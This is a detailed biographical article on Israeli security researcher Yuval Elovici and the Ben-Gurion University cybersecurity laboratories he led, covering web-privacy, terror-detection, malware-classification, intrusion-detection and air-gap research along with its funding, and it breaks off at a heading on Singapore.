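# Yuval Elovici: career and cybersecurity research leadership at Ben-Gurion University

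## Education and the move into security research, 1989 to 2006

Yuval Elovici, born in Beer-Sheva in 1966, is an Israeli computer security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev (BGU), in the same city. He has directed the laboratories that the German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom funds at the university since December 2005, and the university's Cyber Security Research Center since April 2014. In May 2026, his BGU staff page listed him as a full professor and centre director in the Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science's Institute for Software, Systems, and Security.

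Elovici trained first as an engineer and then in a management faculty, and neither of his theses was on computer security. His early security papers date from about 2002, when he was in his mid-thirties and already teaching.

### Two theses outside security

Elovici earned a B.Sc. in computer and electrical engineering from Ben-Gurion University in 1989, with a dean's award for the best final project, and an M.Sc. in the same field in 1991. According to the CV on the university's *Personal Information* page, Dr. Helney Azaria supervised his master's thesis on tracking several targets at once with a parallel computer built from transputers. These 1980s microprocessors had built-in links that let engineers connect many of them to work on one task.

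Tracking several targets is hard because a sensor such as a radar returns a batch of unlabeled readings. The computer has to match each reading to a moving object before it can update its estimate of where that object is heading. Three readings can be matched to three objects in six ways, and ten readings to ten objects in more than 3.6 million. Practical systems discard most of these pairings early, but they still have to finish before the next batch arrives, so engineers divide the work among processors. An engineer trained on this problem learns to draw conclusions from live data under a time limit, and a similar skill is needed to monitor network traffic.

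Little documentation covers the years between Elovici's degrees. The Org's *Yuval Elovici*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists him as a programming team leader for the Israeli government from 1991 and a consultant in computer and network security from 1998. It cites no evidence for either post. If the 1998 date is right, he was advising clients on security before he finished his doctorate.

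Elovici received his doctorate in 2000 from the information systems programme of Tel Aviv University's Faculty of Management, where he studied under Prof. Niv Ahituv. Information systems is the study of how organisations collect, process and use information, including the software, the people who work with it and the managers who pay for it. His dissertation dealt with how organisations evaluate information technology, decide to invest in it and benefit from it over time. These benefits are hard to measure because a firm pays for a new system at the start, while the gains arrive over years and mix with the effects of other changes in the business.

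Elovici remained interested in both subjects after he changed fields. His author biography on the Journal of Information Warfare's *Yuval Elovici* page, which dates from his years as a lecturer, lists his interests as computer security and internet security, then information economics and parallel and distributed systems.

### Posts at BGU

Ben-Gurion University's *Academic Administration* page gives months for Elovici's administrative posts but omits his promotions, so the years of his academic ranks come only from a secondary biography.

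| Date | Post | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Senior teaching assistant and instructor, Department of Industrial Engineering and Management | Secondary biography only |
| 2000 | Lecturer, Department of Information Systems Engineering | Secondary biography only |
| October 2000 to October 2005 | Head of the department's Computing and Infrastructure Committee | Ben-Gurion University |
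| From August 2001 | Member of the University Committee for Information Security | Ben-Gurion University |
| December 2003 to July 2006 | Head of the Software Engineering Program | Ben-Gurion University |
| 2006 | Senior lecturer | Secondary biography only |
| 2007 | Tenure | Secondary biography only |
| 2010 | Associate professor | Secondary biography only |
| 2012 | Full professor | Secondary biography only for the year; the university confirms the rank |

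The two sets of dates are consistent, since a lecturer who joined the department in 2000 could well have taken charge of its computing committee that October, when the department was new. Elovici writes on Ben-Gurion University's *Professional Activities* page that in that role he designed the department's first four computer laboratories and supervised the purchase of the equipment. He later had a larger responsibility as head of the Software Engineering Program, a four-year degree with more than 240 students that two departments ran jointly. He was still its head when he took on the Telekom laboratories at BGU, and he did both jobs for about eight months.

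Elovici's seat on the security committee in August 2001 is the earliest sign in Ben-Gurion University's records of his move into security. The committee set BGU's strategy for computer and network security and checked that the university's authorities complied with privacy law. His teaching also moved toward security, though the course list is undated. BGU's *Educational Activities* page lists third-year courses in data security and in computer and network security, along with graduate courses in applied cryptography and "Privacy in the Electronic Society". It also lists a graduate course on information in decision making, which is closer to the subject of his doctorate. BGU gave him a dean's award for best lecturer in 2005 and another lecturing award in 2011, and he held a career development chair in engineering sciences from 2006 to 2008.

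### PRAW: hiding interests without hiding the user

Elovici's early security research was on web privacy, and his main collaborator was Bracha Shapira, also of BGU. In 2002, they and Adlay Meshiach published a first model and a variant that hid the shared interests of a group. Shapira, Elovici and colleagues (2005) presented the fuller version in *PRAW*, short for "a privacy model for the Web".

PRAW protects against an eavesdropper who monitors a person's traffic, notes the subject of each page and builds a profile of that person's interests. Most security researchers of the time addressed this threat by hiding who was browsing, so that the profile could not be linked to anyone, but this does not help a customer who has to log in. PRAW leaves the user identifiable and makes the profile inaccurate. While the user browses, it keeps generating fake transactions in various fields of interest.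 The eavesdropper receives real and fake requests together under the user's true name and computes a profile from the mixture. Shapira and colleagues measured privacy as the difference between the user's actual profile and the one an eavesdropper might infer.

Researchers in text retrieval often write a profile as a list of weights, one for each topic, and compare two profiles by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the interests match in proportion and 0 when they share no topic. As an invented example, suppose a user makes *n* real queries, all on one topic, and the software adds five fakes for each, spread evenly over *M* other topics. The eavesdropper sees a weight of *n* on the real topic and 5*n*/*M* on each of the others, so the cosine between the true and observed profiles is 1/√(1 + 25/*M*). With five fake topics the cosine is 0.41, and the observed profile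 is a poor guide to the user's interests. With a hundred it is 0.89, because each fake topic gets so few queries that the real interest still stands out. The measure therefore depends on how the fakes are distributed across topics as well as on how many there are.

Elovici, Glezer and Shapira (2005) described a sister project, a search system for online product catalogues, in *Enhancing customer privacy while searching for products and services*. Using a prototype, they found that five fake queries for each real one hid the user's profile most effectively. They left the best vocabulary of fake queries for different users to later research, and acknowledged that they had not tested the system against the statistical methods an intruder might use to pick out the real queries. The publisher, Emerald, gave the paper a "highly commended" award in 2006.

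Elovici, Shapira and Meshiach (2006) ran a similar test on PRAW in *Cluster‐analysis attack against a PRivAte Web solution (PRAW)*. Cluster analysis sorts items into groups by similarity, and an attacker could use it to try to separate real requests from fakes in a mixed stream. The researchers simulated such attacks while varying the system's settings. Even when they tuned the attack to the attacker's greatest benefit, the recovered profile had little similarity to the true one. They admitted two weaknesses. The first transaction of a session was always real, so an observer could single it out; their remedy was to delay it at random and send some fakes first. PRAW also covered only browsing that began with a search engine, not the favourite sites that people open several times a day. The second weakness seems more serious, since regular habits are what a profile records.

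The three designers concluded that PRAW was practical, and wrote that its commercialisation was under way. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because they chose the attack themselves, and a low average similarity between profiles does not stop an attacker from recognising one sensitive query as genuine. An outside analysis, *OB-PWS* (2012) by Balsa and colleagues, used a common framework to examine six web search tools that rely on fake queries, and found vulnerabilities in their designs. Houssiau and colleagues later wrote in *Web Privacy* (2023) that all six tools were flawed and that attackers could use the flaws to uncover sensitive information. PRAW's basic idea was sound enough for others to pursue for two decades, but the 2006 simulations are not enough to call it secure.

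### The terrorist detection system

Within a few years of the September 11, 2001 attacks, Elovici and Shapira were also researching eavesdropping, in a project that targeted terrorists online. ISRAEL21c's *Israeli research targets terrorists on the Net*, a news report from the project's early years, credits the idea to Mark Last, a BGU professor with a laboratory for data mining, the search for patterns in large bodies of data. Elovici and Shapira were members of his group, and the graduate student Omer Zaafrany built his master's project on the work. Last's laboratory also worked on cyberterrorism as a subcontractor to an American institute funded largely by the US Navy. Elovici's part in the project was substantial, since he is the first-named author on several of the project's papers.

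The system works as a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, here suspicious and ordinary browsing. In *Terrorist Detection System*, Elovici and colleagues (2004) described two parts. The training part extracts a profile of terrorists' typical interests from the text of web pages with terror-related content. The detection part monitors users' traffic in real time, compares the content of the pages they open with that profile, and raises an alarm when the two are too similar. The first design thus had examples of only one class, and detection depended on the similarity threshold the operator set.

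Later versions changed the rule for raising an alarm. The advanced system learned the normal interests of the people it monitored and flagged anyone whose reading fell outside them. That rule would also catch an employee with a harmless new hobby. The journal article *Detection of access to terror-related web sites* (2010) describes a system that raises an alarm only when the content is both foreign to the group and similar to terrorist interests.

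The first tests compared the system with intrusion detection, an established way of monitoring a computer or network for signs of an attack. In *Using Data Mining Techniques for Detecting Terror-Related Activities on the Web*, Elovici and colleagues plotted the share of true cases caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold changed. By that measure, their method could outperform an intrusion detection system based on users' commands. The advanced version ran on a network of 38 users, where researchers played the suspects by opening terror-related sites, and it clearly beat the basic version. The 2010 account reports detection of up to 100 per cent, but only with optimal tuning and when the suspect reads a continuous series of terrorist pages.

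Last told ISRAEL21c that the system was close to detecting 95 to 97 per cent of terrorist-related traffic, with 2 to 3 per cent false positives. Dror (2004) reported in *Web Scanner Can Detect Terror Content*, an article for the newspaper *Haaretz*, that it could identify 95 per cent of web pages with terrorism-related content. Both figures concern traffic or pages, and finding people is a different problem. If the same rates held for individuals, in a population of 10,000 that included ten real suspects, the system would catch nine or ten of them. At a 2 per cent false-positive rate, it would also flag about 200 innocent people, so roughly 19 alarms in 20 would be false.

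The researchers simulated suspects by opening terrorist sites and checking whether the system detected it, which tests whether the system can recognise what someone is reading about. But a journalist or a student writing an essay on extremism may open the same pages for hours, and these experiments did not measure how well the system would distinguish such a reader from a recruit.

The system also has to inspect what everyone on the network reads to find the few people it is looking for. In the trial that Last described, this intrusion was small. The team consulted a legal adviser and the university's computing centre, and monitored a limited number of public computers that its own members used. *Enhancement to the Advanced Terrorist Detection System (ATDS)* describes a much wider intended use, which is to monitor the users of a known environment, such as a university or a company, and report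 anyone who is "too" interested in terrorist content. A person could come under suspicion merely for reading, and people who know this may avoid lawful material. The case for the system is that terrorist groups did use the web to recruit and plan, and that no human staff could read the traffic. This is a reason to automate the search, but it leaves open who should see the alarms and what should happen to the people who trigger them.

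PRAW is almost a countermeasure to the terrorist detection system. Its fake transactions are meant to mislead automated programs that infer a person's interests from the pages they open, as that system does. Elovici and Shapira worked on both in the same years. Security researchers often study attack and defence together, and each can improve the other, but here the kind of monitoring that PRAW was designed to defeat was the means of protection in the other project. Elovici also faced this conflict in public service, as a member of an Israeli Justice Ministry committee on changes to privacy law. By his own account, his task there was to present new capabilities of information technology and what they might mean for privacy.

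Elovici continued to use text-analysis methods after the terrorism project. In 2008 he and four co-authors received an honourable mention at an IEEE security conference for applying text categorisation to previously unseen malicious code. This problem was more relevant to his new sponsor, Deutsche Telekom, than individuals' reading habits were.

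## Building the Telekom laboratories and the Cyber Security Research Center

Deutsche Telekom began funding research at BGU in 2004, while Elovici was head of the Software Engineering Program. According to *Securing the Connected World* (2019), the university's brochure for possible partners, the company wanted to protect its networks from malware. The early work included a $4 million project on the security of computer and communication networks. Telekom signed the contract with B.G. Negev Technologies, the company that commercialises the university's research. The Israeli science news site Hayadan reported that Elovici would lead the research group.

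### Medical monitoring applied to networks

The $4 million project combined two lines of BGU research. Yuval Shahar, head of the university's Medical Informatics Research Center, had developed methods of temporal reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from the order and duration of events. Ben-Gurion University said in February 2006 that he had created them to monitor chronic patients and integrate intelligence information. Elovici contributed a data-security architecture for networks.

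A doctor learns much more from three weeks of high blood-sugar readings that began after a change of medicine than from one high reading. A temporal-reasoning program therefore converts time-stamped measurements into statements about periods, such as "high for three weeks", and then searches for meaningful sequences of periods. The same steps can work for a computer. If a machine receives an unfamiliar file, starts contacting hundreds of other machines within ten minutes and continues through the night, each measurement could have a harmless cause, but the sequence resembles the spread of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. This kind of monitor can detect a new worm before anyone has recorded its code. However, experts must describe which sequences matter, and a nightly backup may look much like one of them.

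Shlomi Dolev and Ehud Gudes, both professors of computer science, joined the team. Gil Tahan, a doctoral student in Elovici's department, was the project's chief technology officer.

### The agreement of 2006

On February 6, 2006, Telekom's chief executive, Kai-Uwe Ricke, came to Beer-Sheva to sign a much larger agreement. The company committed $12.1 million over three years to a new institute at BGU, its first for applied research outside Germany. Elovici also signed, as the institute's director. Three department heads assisted him: Shahar for information systems engineering, Amnon Meisels for computer science and Michael Segal for communication systems engineering.

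In a later press release, Deutsche Telekom described the institute at BGU as an academic satellite of its laboratories at the Technical University of Berlin. The institute had the same names as the Berlin laboratories, first Deutsche Telekom Laboratories and later Telekom Innovation Laboratories. Its managers have also called it Deutsche Telekom Innovation Labs Israel.

BGU announced two main research areas for the institute but described three. One was security in telecommunications networks. Customers had to install protection on their own handsets, which was inconvenient, and Telekom wanted to build it into the network so that each customer would have a personal security zone. Another was finding quick ways to combine software components spread over several networks and adapt them to a business customer's processes. The third, "intuitive usability", covered new devices and the dialogue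 between people and machines.

Network security was the closest of these areas to Elovici's own research. Dudu Mimran, the laboratories' chief technology officer, recalled in *A Brief History on the Emerging Cyber Capital of the World* that it was one topic among several in the early years. He remembered a small operation that was the only cyber-related activity in the area when he arrived. By 2013, BGU's description of the laboratories no longer included usability and software integration. It listed network security, real-time big data analysis, and recommender systems, which are programs that predict what a user will like. Elovici's long-time collaborator Bracha Shapira specialised in these programs.

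### Expansion, 2009 to 2014

In October 2009, Ricke's successor, René Obermann, told the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker that Telekom would double its research investment in Israel. Americans for Ben-Gurion University, the university's American support organisation, carried the report as *Deutsche Telekom Doubling R&D Investment in Israel* (2009). Industry observers estimated that Telekom had already spent more than $20 million in Israel, including at least $16 million on the BGU laboratories. The $16 million is close to the sum of the 2006 agreement and the earlier $4 million project, which may explain why it exceeds the $12.1 million Telekom had announced. The company aimed to have 150 people at its Israeli centre, compared with 200 at its German one, and to move the Israeli centre to a planned technology park.

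The move took about four years. On November 26, 2013, BGU opened the expanded laboratories in the Advanced Technologies Park beside its campus. Obermann attended with his successor, Timotheus Höttges. Ben-Gurion University (2013) counted about 100 laboratory members, including university researchers, master's and doctoral students, and programmers.

In 2015, Deutsche Telekom said it had invested nearly 35 million euros in the joint venture between 2006 and 2014. At the exchange rates of the time, the $12.1 million for 2006 to 2008 was about 9 million euros, or 3 million a year. That leaves some 26 million for the next six years, a little over 4 million a year, so annual spending at BGU seems to have risen by roughly half. This is less than the doubling Obermann promised, but it does not mean he broke his promise, which covered research across Israel and mentioned start-ups as well as the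 laboratories.

Telekom also put the institute's 2015 workforce at around 50 colleagues, half the figure BGU had given two years earlier. Telekom probably counted only employees, while BGU included students, but neither defined its terms clearly enough to rule out a real fall in numbers.

### A state sponsor for basic research

In April 2014, BGU signed an agreement with the Israel National Cyber Bureau, part of the Prime Minister's Office, to create the Cyber Security Research Center. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU is a Leader in Cyber Security Ecosystem* (2014) values the agreement at $8.5 million over three years. *Knights of the South*, an article on the Israeli homeland security news site iHLS, puts it at 30 million shekels, which was about the same amount.

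Dan Blumberg, then BGU's deputy vice president for research and development, said that the agreement would advance long-term theoretical research. Israel Science Info's *Prof Yuval Elovici presents cyber security expertise at BGU gala in Paris* describes an initiative that let the centre's members do basic research. The centre also had a practical task, which Americans for Ben-Gurion University (2016) defined as identifying risks and developing ways to protect critical national infrastructure, a term that covers systems such as the electricity grid. The government was therefore paying for longer-term work than most product development, in a field where it had a direct interest.

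Accounts of Elovici's role differ. SecurityWeek's *Ben-Gurion University Gets $8.5 Million for Cyber Research Center* reported that he would oversee CyberSpark, a much wider plan to bring multinational companies, business incubators, army units and government agencies together with BGU researchers in the technology park. iHLS described him only as director of the research centre, which fits the titles he has used since.

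The centre started in temporary rooms in the park while BGU constructed the Carole and Marcus Weinstein building on its campus. The university now lists Elovici's office in that building. By 2019 the centre had three laboratories, for malware analysis, the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections) and advanced cybersecurity.

### Cyber@BGU and its managers

A company and a government agency were now funding neighbouring groups at BGU under the same director. Cyber@BGU, also written CBG, is the umbrella organisation for these groups and for the university's other joint research in cybersecurity, big data and AI. It describes itself as a shared research platform for companies and government organisations. Besides the Telekom laboratories and the Cyber Security Research Center, it includes the Center for Computational Criminology, which BGU and the Israel Police opened in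 2018. Under the data scientist Lior Rokach, researchers there work alongside police cyber investigators to develop AI tools for law enforcement.

The umbrella also includes smaller contracts. By early 2019, the Royal Bank of Canada had invested $2 million in research on defending AI-based systems against cyberattacks, and the software company Amdocs and the payments company PayPal had signed agreements for joint research on AI.

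Elovici heads Cyber@BGU, whose laboratories share staff. Its *meet the team* page lists a single director of operations, Yehudith Naftalovich, who manages budgets, contracts and staffing for several laboratories, and lists Shapira as a researcher at both the Telekom laboratories and the Cyber Security Research Center. A sponsor can therefore draw on people another sponsor has helped train.

Mimran and Oleg Brodt managed the work with Elovici. Mimran had founded several start-ups before he became chief technology officer of the Telekom laboratories, and he is an inventor on more than 50 patents. The title slide of his talk *The Next Tidal Wave of Cyber Wars* (Mimran, 2017) lists his affiliation as both the laboratories and the research centre. His job covered technology and innovation strategy. He credits Elovici with drawing him into university research, which he had never expected to join,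 and regards him as the father of Beer-Sheva's cybersecurity movement. Mimran was there for nearly all of the movement's development, but he was also praising the head of his own organisation.

Brodt led a team in a technology unit of the Israeli army and later worked as a lawyer for high-tech companies. He became research and development director of both the Telekom laboratories and Cyber@BGU, and then Cyber@BGU's chief innovation officer, a role that involves dealing with the private firms around the university. He has since moved to government, and Cybertech's conference profile *Oleg Brodt* lists him as AI lead in the chief technology officer's office at the Israel National Cyber Directorate, the successor to the bureau that co-founded the research centre.

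In an interview for Moment's *How Is Cybersecurity Changing—and What Is Israel's Role?* (2021), Brodt counted 150 researchers and three laboratories, run with Telekom, the National Cyber Bureau and the police. SKEMA Ventures, part of the French business school SKEMA, gives a figure from visiting students for the Telekom laboratories alone. Americans for Ben-Gurion University gives an undated figure for those laboratories and the research centre together. These counts cover different groups, so they cannot be compared to measure growth.

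| Date | Number | Who the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | About 100 | Telekom laboratories: researchers, graduate students and programmers | Ben-Gurion University |
| 2015 | About 50 | Telekom laboratories: "colleagues" the institute employs | Deutsche Telekom |
| 2017 | 50 | Telekom laboratories: researchers | SKEMA Ventures |
| Undated, 2014 or later | About 100 | Telekom laboratories and Cyber Security Research Center: researchers and students | Americans for Ben-Gurion University |
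| January 2019 | More than 160 | All of Cyber@BGU: researchers, students and technical staff | Ben-Gurion University |
| December 2021 | 150 | Researchers in the three laboratories Brodt named | Moment |

### Who sets the questions and who benefits

At the Telekom laboratories, university researchers work on the company's problems. In 2013, BGU described the laboratories' mission as studying technologies that could give Telekom a competitive advantage and creating business opportunities that supported its strategy. The company's needs therefore set the general direction, although it is less clear how Telekom and the university choose individual projects. Most of the researchers are BGU faculty and students. According to Ben-Gurion University (2016), they work on Telekom's behalf and also publish their results as academic articles.

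Telekom and BGU worked together on a project to identify botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Telekom supplied data from its network of honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can record what they do. Few university groups could have collected such data on their own. Shapira and Rokach led a BGU team that used machine learning to find similar patterns in the recorded attacks, reasoning that computers under the same control attack in similar ways. The team identified six botnets, and police could then try to trace each one to its administrator. Mimran said the researchers could also tell whether an attack came from a person or an automated program, and could predict future attacks. BGU's announcement in January 2016 included no error rates for any of these abilities, so it is hard to judge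 how reliable they were.

In *Israel*, a company article from about 2015, Deutsche Telekom credits research by the laboratories' staff with specific product improvements, including to its honeypots. In a 2019 brochure, BGU credits the laboratories with many patents and the company's "most disruptive cybersecurity solutions", but the brochure is promotional and does not identify the products.

The laboratories give students industry experience during their degrees. Asaf Shabtai, a researcher in Elovici's department, has led research projects for Telekom and other sponsors since 2005, six years before he completed his doctorate at BGU. At the 2013 opening, Elovici said that the Telekom affiliation helped BGU attract the best graduate students. He also said that BGU had become "the leading academic institution in Israel in the field of cyber security", and that Telekom's investment deserved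 much of the credit. He was speaking at a ceremony for Telekom and offered no ranking to support the claim. His point about students is more plausible, because graduate students in security need realistic data and well-funded projects, and Telekom could supply both.

Brodt told the SKEMA students that university researchers respond to new trends up to two years sooner than industry does, because they compete to publish while companies concentrate on winning customers and making a profit. A company that works inside a university can therefore learn about a new kind of attack before its competitors do. The two-year figure is his own estimate. Someone still has to turn the research into something Telekom can use, which helps explain why the laboratories have programmers and business-minded managers.

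If commercial pressure makes firms slow to take up new problems, as Brodt argues, a laboratory whose mission is to give one firm an advantage may face some of the same pressure. BGU has reduced this risk by letting the researchers publish and by finding a second sponsor for basic research, the National Cyber Bureau. The bureau had its own priorities, however, and national infrastructure was prominent among them.

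In 2013 Höttges said the laboratories had worked "like a magnet" for other companies in the field. The timing supports him. Brodt recalled that Telekom had been the only such company in Beer-Sheva fifteen years before, and by 2021 he counted fifty multinationals. But he also said the government had decided to make the city a world-class cybersecurity centre, and that the state paid 30 per cent of the salary of every cybersecurity employee there. BGU's brochure cites a Columbia University study of the city's cybersecurity companies that credited local leadership and government support as well as the university's ties with industry. Telekom's early presence probably helped to persuade others to come, but the subsidies would have been a strong attraction without it. Almost all the praise for the partnership comes from the company, the university and their managers.

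### The laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU Leading Innovation at CyberTech Global 2026* (2026) still described Elovici as a head at the Cyber Security Research Center when he represented BGU at a conference in Tel Aviv in February 2026.

The current status of the Telekom laboratories is harder to establish. Telekom now calls its research and development department T-Labs. T-Labs (2025), a web page with news up to May 2026, lists Elovici on the department's team and BGU among its major university partners. T-Labs' undated *Research Cooperation* page also names BGU as a partner but does not mention a separate laboratory in Beer-Sheva. Another T-Labs front page, which advertises a competition open until January 9, 2027, gives a Berlin address only and lists a staff of more than 40 researchers, scientists and corporate experts. BGU counted more than twice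 that number at its own site in 2013, so either T-Labs leaves the university's people out of its total or the operation has become much smaller.

Israeli pages still use the older names. The research portal of IUCC, the Israeli universities' computing centre, lists Elovici as centre director of Deutsche Telekom Innovation Laboratories, but the publications it shows for the laboratories date from 2022 and 2023. His undated home page still lists him as director of Deutsche Telekom Laboratories at BGU. A 2024 biography from Americans for Ben-Gurion University describes him as head of Cyber@BGU and does not mention the Telekom post. Telekom and BGU were still partners in 2026, but the sources do not establish whether the laboratories remain a separate organisation or what they are now officially called.

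## Collaborators, research in Singapore and the company Morphisec

Elovici wrote most of his recent papers with Asaf Shabtai, who is also at BGU. In May 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 33 items by Elovici for 2024, 26 of them with Shabtai, and 15 for the first months of 2025, all with Shabtai. Those totals count a preprint and its published version separately. Excluding preprints, Shabtai co-wrote 14 of the 18 items for 2024 and all nine for 2025.

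### Asaf Shabtai

According to Cyber@BGU, Shabtai took all his degrees at BGU, starting with two bachelor's degrees in 1998 (one in mathematics and computer science, the other in information systems engineering), followed by a master's in 2003 and a doctorate in 2011. Ben-Gurion University's *Asaf Shabtai*, a staff page from August 2026, lists him as a laboratory head in the same institute as Elovici, and he is now a full professor. Cyber@BGU's biographies do not name the doctoral supervisors of Shabtai or the group's other BGU graduates, so it is safer to call them Elovici's collaborators than his former students.

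In 2012, Shabtai, Elovici and Lior Rokach published a short book, *A Survey of Data Leakage Detection and Prevention Solutions*. A data leak happens when confidential information reaches an unauthorized person, often through an employee's mistake. The book distinguishes between data in storage, data moving across a network and data in use on someone's computer, because each needs a different safeguard. A filter on outgoing mail can compare attachments with a company's confidential documents, but it cannot read an encrypted attachment or detect an employee copying a file to a memory stick. Software on the employee's computer can detect the copying, but the company must maintain it on every machine.

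Shabtai and Elovici also worked on Android, Google's operating system for phones. Android mattered to their sponsor because T-Mobile USA, then a Telekom subsidiary, sold the first Android phone in 2008. The group studied the system's weaknesses before that launch and later showed how to add SELinux, a set of access rules that limits the damage a hijacked program can do. With three colleagues, they also built Andromaly, which monitored a phone's processor load, network activity and other measurements, and used classifiers to recognise harmful applications. They did not yet have access to real Android malware, so they wrote four malicious applications for the tests. This was a reasonable way to start, but a detector that passed these tests might still have missed malware written by criminals.

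### How a classifier judges an unknown file

Traditional antivirus programs look for signatures, which are byte sequences from known malware. This method seldom flags a harmless file, but it can't detect new malware until an analyst has obtained a sample. Elovici's group tried to recognise malware that no analyst had seen by training classifiers on general differences between harmful and harmless files.

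The researchers start with a large collection of files already known to be harmful or harmless. Their software cuts each file into short overlapping runs of bytes, called n-grams, and counts them much as a search engine counts the words in a document. There are almost 16.8 million possible runs of three bytes, so the researchers keep only those that best separate the two classes. These are the features, and the software records how often each one occurs in each file. A learning algorithm uses these frequencies to find a rule that distinguishes harmful files from harmless ones. When a new file arrives, the software measures the same features and applies the rule to get a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software labels the file malicious.

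Moskovitch, Elovici and colleagues tested this approach on more than 30,000 files in *Unknown Malcode Detection via Text Categorization and the Imbalance Problem* (2008), which earned the honourable mention from the IEEE conference. They criticised earlier experiments for using the same proportion of malware in training and testing, which real conditions rarely match. Assuming that about 10 per cent of files in practice would be malicious, they reached accuracy above 95 per cent.

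As with the terrorist detection system, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare. If *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious files the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless files it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table applies this formula to a hypothetical classifier that catches 95 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless files, checking a million files.

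| Malicious share of files | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

This classifier looks almost perfect on a balanced test set. But if only one file in a thousand is malicious, its designers would have to cut the false-positive rate from about 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent for nine in ten alarms to be correct. A network operator such as Telekom, which handles huge numbers of ordinary files, is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

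One remedy is to give suspicious files a second check by running them in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and observing what they do. This takes longer, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox, but the test can expose a program that hides its contents by compression or encryption. In a related experiment on computer worms, also published in 2008, Moskovitch, Elovici and Rokach studied behaviour. They recorded 323 measurements from computers and found that 20 were enough to detect unknown worms with an average accuracy above 90 per cent.

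Classifiers also go out of date as malware changes, and experts have time to label only some of the new files. Nir Nissim, a co-author of the 2008 file study who later headed the Malware Lab at the Cyber Security Research Center, worked on active learning, in which the software selects the files whose labels would improve it most. Nissim completed his BGU doctorate in 2016.

### Rokach, Shapira and Puzis

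Rokach earned his degrees at Tel Aviv University and joined BGU in 2005. He specialises in ensembles, which combine the predictions of several classifiers to reduce the effect of any one classifier's errors, and he founded the university's machine learning and big data laboratories. Bracha Shapira, who designed PRAW with Elovici, chaired their department from 2011 to 2017. In 2016, Yisroel Mirsky published a smartphone dataset for security research with Shapira, Rokach, Shabtai and Elovici.

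Rami Puzis wrote his BGU dissertation on where to place the monitors of an intrusion detection system in a large network. An operator cannot afford to monitor every router, and monitoring the busiest ones can waste money because their traffic may overlap. If two routers each carry 40 per cent of the traffic, most of it the same, and a third carries a different 25 per cent, the best pair to monitor is one of the busy routers and the third. Puzis and Elovici used the mathematics of complex networks to find the group of routers that is most influential together.

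The same analysis can help an eavesdropper. In a 2009 article with Dana Yagil and Dan Braha, Puzis and Elovici showed that attackers could undermine web users' anonymity by pooling observations from a small number of routers.

### Mirsky and Kitsune

Mirsky received his doctorate from BGU in 2018 and spent two years at the Georgia Institute of Technology before returning as a lecturer. According to the website of the Zuckerman fellowship programme, which supports him, his doctorate was on securing computers with machine learning. His home page lists joint papers with Elovici from 2015 onward. Their best-known intrusion detection system is Kitsune, which they presented with Tomer Doitshman and Shabtai at a leading network security conference in 2018.

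The malware classifiers needed labelled examples of both malicious and benign software. Kitsune trains small neural networks called autoencoders using only normal traffic from the network it protects. An autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. After training, it reconstructs traffic similar to normal traffic well, and a large reconstruction error suggests something has changed.

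For each packet, Kitsune updates 115 statistics about recent traffic, such as how much data a device has sent and how regularly. It calculates them over several periods, from a tenth of a second to a minute, and gives older packets less weight, so it does not have to store them. Kitsune then groups the statistics that tend to rise and fall together and gives each group its own autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes in their errors and produces one score for the packet. If the score exceeds a threshold, Kitsune raises an alarm.

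This design can detect a change in the relationship between two measurements even when each looks normal by itself. For example, a security camera may normally send more data whenever it sends more packets. If malware makes it send many tiny packets, the packet count and data volume may both stay within their usual ranges, but the combination is new.

The researchers tested Kitsune with nine attacks on two networks, one of surveillance cameras and one of everyday connected devices. The attacks included scans for weaknesses, attempts to overload equipment, interception of video, and infection with Mirai, malware that adds such devices to botnets. Kitsune performed about as well as detectors that could process the whole dataset at once. It also ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, so an ordinary router might be able to run it.

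These tests used small networks in 2018, and Kitsune's designers acknowledged that it may learn an attack as normal if the attacker is already active during training. A new device or a software update can also look abnormal and cause false alarms. Arp and colleagues later reported in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022) that a simple statistical rule about traffic volume detected the infection in the Mirai data more accurately than Kitsune. Their result does not cover the other eight attacks, but it suggests that the Mirai test was too easy to show the value of a neural network.

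### Guri, Nassi and leaks from isolated computers

Armies and operators of critical infrastructure keep some computers air-gapped, meaning physically separate from the internet and from less secure networks. From 2014, Mordechai Guri, Elovici and colleagues at BGU published a series of studies showing that malware already on an air-gapped computer could pass data to a nearby receiver through physical side effects of the equipment's operation.

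The studies drew attention because they challenged a safeguard that organisations reserve for their most important secrets. One appeared in 2015 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference. Mirsky, who co-wrote several of them, spoke on the subject to security professionals in Austria and Tokyo in 2016.

The practical importance of these channels is less certain. The attacker must first get malware onto the isolated computer and then have a receiver close enough to collect the data, and a guarded building makes both difficult. Some of the channels were also very slow. In BitWhisper, a 2015 study by Guri, Matan Monitz, Mirsky and Elovici, the maximum was eight bits an hour, so an eight-character password would take about eight hours. Other channels were far faster, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme had already shown that malware can reach isolated equipment.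 The threat is most credible where a well-funded attacker wants a small, valuable secret, such as an encryption key. For most organisations, stolen passwords and infected email are more pressing threats.

Ben Nassi's work with Elovici also concerns information that equipment leaks unintentionally. Their papers in 2023 and 2024 showed that light from a device can reveal its cryptographic keys. Nassi and Mirsky also worked with Elovici on attacks against AI systems.

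### Singapore, from 2014

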